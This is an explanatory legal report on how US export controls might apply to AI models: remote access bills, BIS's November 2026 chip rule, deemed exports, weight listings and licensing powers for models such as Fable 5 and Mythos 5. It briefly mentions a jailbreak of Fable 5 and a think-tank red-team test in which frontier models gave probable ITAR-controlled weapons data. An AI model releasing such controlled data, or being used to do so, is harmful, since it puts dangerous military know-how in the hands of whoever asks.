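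The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House text (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) defines it as access by a foreign person, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction that is physically somewhere else. BIS could require licenses for remote access and penalize violations only after the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned rules and their economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

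An earlier version of the bill passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced it in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, a month earlier. Latham & Watkins reported in March that the legislation was waiting in the Senate Banking Committee. After the June letter, IAPS was still proposing that the committee amend it.

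The House bill would cover more uses of AI models than the Senate bill. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, any foreign person and any kind of network access. A model on a server in Virginia is an item in the United States, so the House bill would probably let BIS require a license for the accountant's chat. The Senate bill covers only items on the Commerce Control List, users connected to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and "infrastructure as a service", which means renting raw computing power. It would not cover using a finished program over the internet, which includes chatting with a model. IAPS wants the Senate to add platforms on which customers train and run models, but to keep the restriction to listed items.

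House members may not have noticed how broad their version was. One cosponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill defined remote access in terms of people of concern from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text before the House had no such limit.

Mayer Brown thinks the bill suggests that BIS lacks the power to control remote access today, because Congress would not need to authorize such control if Commerce already had the authority. The bill's sponsors did not all describe current law the same way. Lawler told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", and McCormick has said BIS has no authority to require a license in such cases. But Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law does "not explicitly cover" remote access.

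I would not put much weight on the bill either way. Courts are usually wary of using a later Congress's opinions to interpret an earlier statute, and this bill reflects the opinion of only one chamber. Legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. The bureau's own record is better evidence. BIS appears to lack the power under its current regulations, because it defined export as a closed list, left services out, and told industry for years that using software remotely was not an export of it. The answer under the statute is less certain because its definition of export uses the word "includes", which may leave room for other activities. Even under the statute, Commerce would have to persuade a court that an item that never moves has been transmitted, or that an answer about payroll tax reveals the technology of the model that wrote it.

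Passing the Senate version unchanged could weaken Commerce's position on this point. A company fighting another letter like Anthropic's could argue that Congress had considered remote access and chosen to cover rented computing power but not hosted software.

### Licensing the chips instead

In November 2026 the administration used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, to restrict remote computing without waiting for the Senate. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The rule took effect on November 19 and also removed the entry for model weights from the control list.

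The new section, 744.24, is an end-use control on advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that anyone, anywhere in the world, needs a license to export, reexport or transfer these chips if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

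"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power. An H100 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centers that operate as one count together, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

Nobody disputes that shipping chips to a data center in Malaysia is an export, and the data center's customers are a reason to require a license for the shipment. BIS therefore does not have to claim that a Chinese company renting those chips has received an export.

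BIS had restricted remote use of exported hardware before the November rule. Its 2009 opinion described a license exception for exported computers that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, even remotely. BIS declined to apply that condition to cloud services where nobody could tell which machine was serving which user. The November rule avoids this problem by counting the computing power that a whole data center provides to the restricted companies, so nobody has to trace a customer to a particular chip. BIS had taken a step in this direction in January 2026, when it required applicants under its new chip policy to list remote users with ties to China and several other countries.

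The rule comes closest to regulating access itself when the chips are already in place. In 2016 BIS widened the definition of "in-country transfer" to include a change in end use, although four commenters objected that exporters could not know about or control such changes. A Malaysian data center that takes on a large Chinese customer may therefore need a license even though no chip has moved. Data centers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable.

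| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | Remote access itself | Remote access itself | Shipping chips, or changing their use abroad |
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List | Advanced AI chips and servers, with related software and technology |
| Users | Any foreign person | Those tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Companies based, or with a parent based, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country |
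| Covers a chat with a model hosted in the United States? | Probably | No | No |

The administration chose this design five months after the Anthropic letter, to address a problem that was entirely about remote access. Officials could have written a simpler rule if they had been confident that remote access was already an export. But they may just have preferred the legally safer option, and Commerce has not disavowed the broader reading that Anthropic acted on.

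The same technique could work for a model if a company wanted to put the weights in a foreign data center. Sending the weights abroad would be the export, and BIS could make the license depend on whom the data center serves. But the technique does not work when the weights stay in Virginia, because there is no shipment to put a condition on. For the same reason, section 744.24 does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting chips that have never left the United States.

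## Why do export rules reach people inside the United States?

Export rules reach people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats a release of technology to a foreign person there as an export to that person's country. A French accountant who uses a model hosted in Virginia probably receives no export, but a Canadian engineer who works at the laboratory that built the model and opens its weights probably does, even if neither she nor the weights ever leave California.

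### How the rule works

The rule is based on the idea that people take what they know home with them. For example, a US company that shares infrared camera technology with a Chinese national in its US office may need the same license as it would to send the technology to China, according to New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*. The worry is that hostile countries could use civilian technology to upgrade their armed forces, according to *Export Controls* (2011), an audit by GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

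Commerce created the rule by regulation, and Congress wrote it into ECRA in 2018, so it has a much firmer legal basis than any claim about remote access.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* (2023) explains that an employer needs a license only if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a license. The second condition exempts many people. For example, if a company could email a document to Ottawa without a license, it can show the document to a Canadian employee in Texas without one.

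The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a person's home country as the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence, even if they have several nationalities. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became Canadian therefore counts as Canadian. In 2005 the Commerce Department considered using the country of birth instead, but dropped the idea the next year after universities and companies objected.

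The State Department's arms rules, ITAR, are stricter. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, they treat a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident, so the same engineer counts as both Canadian and Iranian. ITAR also treats performing a defense service for a foreign person as an export, whereas BIS mostly does not regulate services. A provider would therefore have a much harder time defending remote access if the State Department ever classified its model as a weapon.

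The rule also applies to technology abroad. If a US company's London office shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer, the release is a deemed reexport to India. The June 2026 directive covered these releases too.

### Who is exempt

US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons, so an employer needs no license to show them anything the EAR controls. Almost everyone else is a foreign person, including the tourists, students, visiting scholars, airline crews and diplomats listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Length of stay makes no difference, so an engineer who has worked in Seattle for ten years on temporary visas is still a foreign person. ITAR exempts the same four groups, according to eCFR's *Foreign person*.

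People easily confuse this test with a test of nationality. After the June letter, a rumor spread that Anthropic's Andrej Karpathy had lost access to his company's models because he was not American. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out of His Own Company's Most Powerful* repeated the claim in its headline, then explained that he holds a green card and that the ban did not apply to him.

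### How universities and chip companies comply

Employers often have to consider the rule before a foreign worker arrives, because they must certify on the I-129 work-visa form whether the worker will need a deemed-export license. Universities avoid many of these restrictions because BIS does not control the results of research that scientists intend to publish. For work that is still controlled, they use technology control plans, which specify who may see a controlled item and how the institution will keep it from everyone else.

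Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes such a plan for an AI laboratory. The laboratory would screen staff, restrict digital and physical access, train employees in the rules, log how they use internal models and regularly audit these measures. The article argues that this would reduce the risk without shutting out foreign researchers. It also warns that an internal model without its public safeguards might tell employees how to build something on a control list, a risk that guarding only the weights would not address.

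Chip companies got easier treatment. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licenses to send certain advanced chip technology to China, and it presumed it would refuse them. But it did not require a license to share the same technology with Chinese nationals working in the United States. BIS and the departments that reviewed the decision had concluded that requiring one could damage US companies' innovation and technological lead. They relied partly on the companies to track who had access, reasoning that a leak could ruin a company or lead to prosecution.

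The Inspector General warned in 2023 that this could let controlled technology reach China's military. In a later audit, the office objected to the lack of checks behind the exemption, not to the exemption itself. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, BIS had no program to find out whether companies' internal controls worked and had declined to draw up a plan to reduce the risk.

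Refusals under the rule appear to have been rare, though the data are old. Commerce approved 822 of 825 deemed-export applications in 2001, according to a GAO review. Deemed exports accounted for about 846 of the 12,446 license applications that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed in fiscal year 2003, or 7 percent, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported. Delay is probably a bigger burden than refusal. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days for all license applications in 2025, a year that included a 43-day government shutdown.

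Enforcement was also light. Ackerman reported in SIGNAL Online that Commerce fined 14 companies a total of roughly $2.3 million from fiscal 2004 through 2009, or an average of about $160,000 each. GAO found no violations in its 2006 review of universities but still urged closer scrutiny, as the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) noted with some surprise.

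These numbers could mean that employers comply or that nobody checks closely. GAO's audits give some support to the second explanation. In 2002, GAO recommended that Commerce monitor whether license holders kept to their security conditions, and in 2011 it found that Commerce still had no program to do so. A BIS official later said the agency had carried out the 2002 recommendations, but the Inspector General did not verify this.

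### Six acts of access

Suppose five people send the same harmless coding question to Fable 5 on the evening of June 12, and one of them then opens the model's weights. The "ordinary rule" below means the EAR as BIS applied them before the letter.

| Person and act | Ordinary rule | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Ohio sends a prompt | No license | No license |
| Permanent resident in the US sends a prompt | No license | No license |
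| Person with asylum in the US sends a prompt | No license | No license |
| Canadian engineer on a work visa at the laboratory sends a prompt | No license, since a prompt probably releases no technology | License, if using the model counts as a release |
| Canadian developer in Toronto sends a prompt | No license, since BIS has said that remote use of software is not an export | License, if remote use counts as an export |
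| The same engineer opens the weights | Probably a deemed export to Canada, but BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for weights | License |

The letter also covered exports to every country, so a user's location matters as well as their status. If the US citizen had asked her question from a hotel in Toronto, Anthropic would have had the same reason to block her as it had to block the Canadian developer.

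The two Canadians' prompts raise separate legal questions, so a court could decide one without settling the other. The developer's case depends on whether anything left the United States, while the engineer's depends on whether the model revealed any technology to her.

The last row is surprising because the ordinary rule was so permissive. Before June 12, even a Chinese engineer at the laboratory could probably have opened the weights without a license, unless the company knew of a forbidden end use such as military intelligence. The letter required a license even for a Canadian.

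### Weights and the people who fix them

The directive most clearly covered opening the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control, because they are the technology itself. Someone who can open the file may be able to copy it and run the model elsewhere, without safeguards or monitoring by the provider.

A company could still argue that weights are closer to object code, which the deemed-export rule does not cover, or that an engineer learns nothing from reading billions of numbers. The second argument is weak because the EAR definition of technology includes information for use, and a person needs the weights to use the model, whether or not anyone can read them. The definition also lists "models" among the forms that technology can take, but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, so it was not written with models like Fable 5 in mind.

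The people with this kind of access also repair the model. Anthropic fixed the Amazon jailbreak with a new classifier, and testing it would have meant attacking Fable 5, changing the safeguard and attacking the model again. A foreign engineer needed a license to do that work. Licenses took an average of 62 days in 2025, and at that pace hers would have arrived about six weeks after the 18-day shutdown ended.

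The June 26 exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees did not help with this because it left out Fable 5, the model whose safeguards needed repair.

Rozenshtein's larger worry is that US laboratories will find it much harder to hire the people they depend on if foreign staff need licenses to access the weights. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* suggested that applying a rule like the letter's to every laboratory might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all. That is an overstatement, because Commerce could grant licenses or exempt staff, as it did for Mythos 5. But development would depend on Commerce's permission, and a laboratory could suddenly lose part of its research team.

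The government weighed this cost for chips in 2022 and decided that keeping Chinese engineers at work was worth the risk. It again exempted certain deemed exports in a later rule on advanced technologies, to avoid disruption, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. A supporter of the letter could answer that chipmaking know-how is hard to take in full, while a copy of the weights is the entire product. That is a good reason to control who can copy the weights, but a much weaker reason to include Canadians in an order that cites Chinese and Russian military intelligence.

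### The conflict with hiring law

Congress took part of ECRA's definition of a foreign person from the immigration statute that prohibits discrimination in hiring. ECRA, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, excludes from that definition any "protected individual" under the statute, so refugees and people with asylum are exempt. The hiring law bars most employers from rejecting or firing these people because of their citizenship status, unless another law requires it.

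The two laws are therefore fairly compatible if an employer follows them exactly. It can deny a Canadian on a work visa access to the weights until a license arrives, but export controls give it no reason to deny access to a refugee or a green-card holder. Employers get into trouble when they simplify this to "US citizens only". In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum by wrongly claiming that export rules prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

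Anthropic's description of the letter as covering "any foreign national" could have led employers to make the same mistake. A manager who took those words literally would have locked out permanent residents and refugees whom the letter did not cover and whom the hiring law protects.

Workers on temporary visas have less protection. The law on citizenship status does not cover them, so a laboratory that expects more letters like this one may be able to legally avoid hiring them. It can't reject applicants for being of Chinese or Iranian origin, which is a separate kind of discrimination. But under the ordinary export rule, a person's country determines whether the company needs a license, which gives employers a reason to prefer some nationalities over others.

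### Why a consumer service can't sort its users

US employers can find out who is a foreign person because they have to check new workers' documents. But a consumer service usually knows only an email address, an internet address and whatever the user typed into a form. The R Street Institute points out that the form does not ask for nationality, and that a cheap virtual private network can disguise a user's location.

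Asking for a passport would not have been enough. The permanent resident in the example might hold a Canadian passport, like the engineer, and the person with asylum might have no valid passport. Anthropic would also have needed proof of citizenship from the Americans. The R Street Institute calls compliance "completely impossible", but a company with months to prepare could collect these documents, though it would lose many customers who would rather not send them.

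The letter was in one respect easier to follow than the ordinary rule, because a service needed to know only whether a user was a foreign person, not which country the person came from. To apply the ordinary rule to each answer, a service would need to know both. In an example from Just Security, the same controlled information might need no license for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be off limits to a Russian in Russia.

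With business accounts, the customer may have to track which of its workers use the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a company could trigger a deemed export if its foreign employees or contractors used a controlled model through its internal tools, even indirectly. The same could happen if its software automatically sent their requests to the model. An American bank with one programmer on a work visa would have to know which of its systems call Fable 5 and whether any of that programmer's requests pass through them.

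## Which legal powers could put a model under license?

An export needs a license only if a BIS rule requires one for that item, destination or user. BIS can make such a rule for an AI model in four ways. It can put the model's weights on the Commerce Control List, use section 4817 of ECRA, which covers emerging technologies, or invoke an end-use control such as the military-intelligence rule. It can also use 0Y521, a temporary class for items it has not yet had time to list properly. Lutnick's June letter cited section 4817 and the military-intelligence rule.

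### Listing the weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has listed model weights once, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and cleaning the training data did not.

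BIS chose computing power as a reasonable proxy for a model's capability. Developers set a computing budget before they start training, so they would know early whether the entry applied to them. BIS saw no point in controlling smaller models, because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

Above the threshold, the license requirement applied to every country, and BIS planned to presume denial for most of them. It reasoned that a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group the whole model, because weights are easy to copy. The entry also covered weights that a foreign company trained abroad, if the company used advanced chips subject to US rules.

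Exemptions removed much of this control. Companies based in 18 friendly places, including Canada, France, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a license if they met security conditions. Published weights were exempt, and so were open models that someone had trained a little further. Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt, because there would be little reason to steal them. The entry would therefore have covered fewer models as open models improved. If a Chinese laboratory had published the weights of a better model than an American company's closed one, the American company could have exported its own weights without a license.

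| | ECCN 4E091 | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except those weaker than the best open model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by name |
| Sending weights to a French cloud company | No license if the company met security conditions | License |
| Foreign engineer at a US laboratory opens the weights | Exempt | License |
| Foreign customer uses the model through an app or API | No new restriction | License, if remote use counts as an export |
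| Time to comply | Four months | None |

BIS published the rule on January 15, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Pillsbury wrote that this left companies to make their own risk-based decisions.

BIS formally removed the entry from the regulations on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. It did not send the White House a draft rule on the subject until February 2026, and it withdrew that draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Some commentary, including the Harvard Law Review essay on Fable, treats the earlier announcement as the rescission.

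On June 12, Commerce still had an export control entry for model weights but did not use it. The entry would have done little for the officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, because it did not cover hosted access and exempted foreign staff. Commerce would also have had to reverse its promise not to enforce the entry.

The threshold has also become a less reliable measure of capability. Anthropic said on December 4, 2026, that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. BIS recognized part of the problem in 2025, when it noted that better algorithms let closed developers get more capability from the same computing power. It promised to consider better measures as they became available.

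A new entry would therefore need a different measure. BIS already had a starting point in its exemption for weaker closed models, which compared models by their scores on widely used benchmarks. Companies could classify their own models or ask BIS to do it, and the government's AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department could issue technical opinions. But computing power is much easier to measure than ability, and a developer can't know a model's benchmark scores before training it.

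### The emerging-technology power

Section 4817 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. § 4817) is the closest Congress has come to writing a power over new technologies such as AI. It requires officials to identify a technology before the Commerce Secretary can control it.

The President runs a standing process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The President and the agencies must consider how far a technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. They must also give the public notice and time to comment.

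Congress expected that Commerce would sometimes need to act quickly, so it allowed interim controls. It gave the example of "informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes an is-informed letter, so Lutnick chose an instrument that Congress had approved. But the Secretary can impose interim controls only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", meaning through the interagency process. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the letter arrived, too short a time to publish a notice about the model and read the replies.

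Interim controls would still have some use if they had to wait for the whole identification process, because a permanent regulation can take many months to write after officials have identified a technology, and a letter can fill the gap. This weakens the argument Commerce could make that such a wait would make interim controls useless.

In late 2018 BIS asked the public which emerging technologies it should control, and suggested AI as one of them. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* describes a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which criticized Commerce for seeking comments in January 2019 and August 2020 without producing the lists of technologies to control. Cremean likewise found in 2025 that the government had been slow to list AI despite flagging it as a high-risk technology.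 "Artificial intelligence" is also a very broad category that includes both spam filters and Mythos 5.

In July the head of BIS told Congress that the directive had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. That may be true under the military-intelligence rule, but it makes section 4817 harder to defend as a legal basis, unless the departments had already identified the technology separately. Four House members had asked Lutnick in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the interagency and notice process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

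The Secretary must also consider which countries the United States already restricts, and who might use the technology and for what. It is hard to see how Lutnick did so in a letter that treated Canada the same as China, although a duty to consider something is easy to meet. Congress added that Commerce need not require a license when a company sells a finished product that it generally makes available to its customers. Commerce may still require one, but the provision suggests that Congress was more worried about know-how than about products on general sale.

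Section 4817 also covers only "technology", so Commerce would have to show that a model is technology. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The firm adds that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that the models are necessary to develop, produce or use. Commerce could answer this objection for the weights, which BIS had classified as technology in 4E091, but it would have more trouble with a chat service.

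Congress barred Commerce from using section 4817 to control certain things, including the informational materials that IEEPA protects and technologies that US foreign-investment law already counts as critical. Those technologies include items on the Commerce Control List for reasons of regional stability.

BIS had put 4E091 on the list for that reason, and the entry was still there in June. If either model had taken 10^26 operations to train, Anthropic could have argued that the entry barred Commerce from using section 4817 at all, even though Commerce was refusing to enforce the entry. The argument would be technical, but the text supports it.

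### The military-intelligence rule

Section 744.22 suits a letter better. Paragraph (b) covers "any item subject to the EAR" that poses an unacceptable risk, so it doesn't matter whether a model is software or technology, or how much computing went into it. It does not require the Bureau of Industry and Security to seek public comment first or to show that the technology is new.

The problem is that the rule concerns the military intelligence services of a short list of countries, while Lutnick's letter applied to every destination and every foreign person.

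Commerce's best defense of a worldwide license requirement is the risk of diversion, in which an honest buyer in one country resells an item to a dishonest buyer in another or loses it to a thief. BIS gave this reason in 2025 for requiring a license for model weights worldwide, since a thief can immediately send copies anywhere. On this reasoning, a worldwide requirement for the weights of Mythos 5 would fit section 744.22 fairly well.

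With hosted access, an accountant in Lyon never holds the model, so she could divert only the answers she receives and her password. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account under a French name, but he would then be the user himself. BIS could have covered him by requiring a license for any account that Anthropic had reason to link to one of the named intelligence services.

BIS must also inform the company about "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)". Lutnick's letter specified two products and covered everyone abroad. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or end use.

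Commerce has a better case on the risk itself. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities give the finding some factual basis. The letter named no military-intelligence uses, but Commerce could have relied on the users instead. A military-intelligence "use" has to involve items on the US weapons list or closely related ones, so breaking into a foreign ministry's email might not count. A military-intelligence "user" is any of the covered services, such as Russia's GRU, whatever it wants the model for.

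Commerce needs only one valid legal basis for the letter, but it can't combine parts of two. Section 4817 has no fixed list of countries, but it requires a process that Commerce appears to have skipped. Section 744.22 doesn't require that process, but it depends on a risk from particular countries. Neither section allows Commerce to act both as quickly and as broadly as it did in the letter.

### The temporary class

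BIS had a more public option in the 0Y521 class, which is for items that BIS thinks it should control but that no entry on the list describes. The Y stands for the type of item, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. BIS can add an item, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, because it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. The classification lasts for a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

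BIS used the class for AI in January 2020, when it added software that helps people train neural networks to pick out objects in satellite and aerial images. It required a license to export the software to any country except Canada. Cremean has this control, among others, in mind when she describes existing rules on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche products.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for frontier models once it has identified the technical features that concern it. All developers would then know the government's threshold, and the control would apply to every company with a similar model. BIS could impose the control quickly because a rule can take effect before the public comments on it.

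Describing the item would be the hard part. BIS already lists some hacking tools, but Fable 5 is a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking. If Anthropic's retests are right, several other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, so an entry based on that ability would have covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. An entry covering only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have required Commerce to say publicly how they differed from other models, which Lutnick's letter did not do.

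A listing also would not solve the problem of remote use, because chatting from abroad with a model on a server in Virginia would still not be an export.

### Treating the answers as the controlled item

Commerce could avoid that problem by controlling the model's answers, since those are sent to the user and may themselves be "technology." The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised this possibility, according to the Harvard Law Review essay.

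BIS would not need a new power to put a model under license. The Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security that existing rules control information based on what it is for, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The same is true of ITAR, which covers "technical data" about weapons, such as missile guidance plans.

The institute tested whether this could happen, working with an expert who used to analyze for the State Department whether products fell under ITAR. They asked publicly available frontier models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment on the ITAR control list, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

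The tests show that the problem exists but not how large it is, because the institute presented them as a proof of concept and did not measure how often models give such answers. It withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a roadmap, so outsiders can't easily check the findings. Nobody built anything from the answers to see whether they were correct. Correctness also matters legally, because a wrong instruction is hardly "necessary" to make a weapon.

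The tests also covered only ITAR, so they give no direct evidence about the civilian and dual-use technology that BIS regulates. But they probably understate what a determined user could get, since a jailbreak might have produced more.

If a model's answer is an export, the exporter under the EAR is the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control sending it. The Law Reform Institute argues that the foreign user can't be the exporter, because he receives the information. That leaves the company that built the model and gave him access. The institute adds that a jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company, because civil liability does not depend on fault.

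AI companies could reply that in 2009 BIS did not treat cloud providers as exporters of their customers' data, and that in 2016 it generally held the hacker responsible for stolen technology, not the company he stole it from.

The comparisons to a cloud company and a hacker are both imperfect. A cloud company rents out computers, but an AI company also supplies the model that writes the answer. A hacker takes a document that already exists, while a jailbreaker gets the company's own system to write one and send it to him. The Law Reform Institute probably has the better argument when a model answers a plain question with controlled information. The law is less clear when a user has spent days breaking the safeguards, and neither BIS nor the State Department had given guidance on that case when the institute wrote.

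Even if a model's answers counted as exports, that would not justify the June letter, which required a license for the models themselves. Most of their answers would reveal no controlled technology, and the models had not yet generated the harmful ones, so users had at most the "potential access" that BIS says is not a release.

Companies would also struggle to apply the rules answer by answer, because experts can need hours to decide whether a document contains controlled information and a chatbot has to answer in seconds. The Law Reform Institute concludes that companies can't reliably classify each answer, can't block whole technical fields without ruining their products, and can't ignore the rules without risking penalties. It wants the government to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and expect less elsewhere. BIS could act on that advice without requiring a license for the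 whole model, by penalizing a company that kept giving out listed technology after a warning.

### What the published exclusion protects

All four routes, and the control of answers, apply only to items subject to the EAR. Section 734.7 excludes published information and software, and this exclusion works differently for open weights, hosted models and individual answers.

A developer that posts weights for anyone to download has the clearest protection from licensing. Note 1 to 4E091 exempted published weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described this as consistent with its general practice. Because published weights are entirely outside the EAR, BIS can't use section 744.22 to restrict them, even if it knows that the GRU has downloaded a copy.

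Open weights may not count as published if their license forbids people to pass them on, even when anyone can download them.

The exclusion also gives developers an odd incentive to publish a model's weights, because doing so can free the model from export controls even though it gives foreign intelligence services the most access. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on June 11, Commerce would have had no item to control on June 12. Posting them after the letter would have been much riskier, because Commerce could have argued that the upload was itself an unlicensed export.

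BIS could close this gap, at least in part, by amending its own regulation, as it did for some encryption software. In 2025 it chose not to, reasoning that open weights helped small companies and safety researchers and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It said the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and that the government would keep monitoring them.

Hosted models have a weaker claim to the exclusion in section 734.7. The Harvard Law Review essay calls that section a "plausible out" for Anthropic because it covers widely disseminated software. But Anthropic had not disseminated Fable 5, since the millions of people who could use it could not download it, and Mythos 5 was not open to the public.

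The exclusion is more useful to Anthropic as a fallback. If Commerce persuaded a court that using a model reveals its technology to the user, Anthropic could reply that it had revealed Fable 5's technology to anyone who opened an account between June 9 and June 12, which looks a lot like publishing it. Commerce would probably answer that users had to accept terms of use and never received anything they could share freely. That answer is reasonable, but it comes close to admitting that users never received the technology.

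A chatbot's answer does not count as published just because the chatbot is public. The Law Reform Institute points out in Just Security that the model writes the answer for one person, and nobody else sees it. The answer can still be exempt if the information in it was already public, as when a user asks how a jet engine works and the model repeats a textbook. Models learn largely from public text, so this exemption probably covers most of what they write.

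The difficult answers combine scattered public facts into instructions that nobody had written down before. The institute argues that such an answer can be controlled even if all of its sources are public. Control is more likely under ITAR, which recognizes only certain channels of publication, such as bookstores and public libraries. An answer that draws only on public websites could therefore be exempt under the EAR but controlled under ITAR.

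## What did the fights over encryption exports settle?

Posting software on an open website normally takes it outside the EAR. But from the end of 1996 until January 2000, the Commerce Department treated posting encryption software online as an export that needed a license, even though anyone could ship the same code abroad printed in a book. Three Americans sued over the encryption rules of the 1990s, and their cases are the closest precedent for licensing an AI model. The cases resolved less than people often assume, because the government loosened the rules before any appeals court had reached a final decision on whether they were constitutional.

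### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For a long time its main users were armies, diplomats and spies, and the State Department controlled it as a weapon. The munitions list had an entry for software with "the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted this entry alongside those for tanks, body armor and radar. Officials feared that foreign targets would use encryption, leaving the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, unable to read their messages. They did not fear that encryption would hurt anyone directly.

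University researchers upset this arrangement in the 1970s, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its conferences on cryptography might break the arms export rules. Stanford's lawyers were more confident that they could defend a professor than a student, so on their advice Hellman himself presented the work of two of his students at a symposium that October.

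In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the arms export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing cryptographic ideas. That year an appeals court read the rules on technical data narrowly in a case about a different technology, and the State Department later adopted the court's reading.

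The NSA then sought researchers' cooperation. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education proposed that authors voluntarily send the agency their manuscripts before publication. The NSA could suggest changes, which authors could ignore without penalty. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group who had briefly been under a government secrecy order for one of his own inventions, dissented. Some researchers sent in papers, but the practice faded as the field grew.

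### Zimmermann and the 40-bit limit

Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. It appeared on the internet in 1991 and soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had exported a munition without a license, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. So no court decided whether putting a program where foreigners could download it was an export under the arms rules. While the investigation was open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could mail to Europe and scan.

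Software companies got a compromise based on key length. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys that an attacker may have to try. From 1992 a company could get quick approval to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possibilities. That was already too few to keep messages secure. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with Netscape's export-grade software in eight days, using spare computing time on about 120 workstations and a couple of larger machines.

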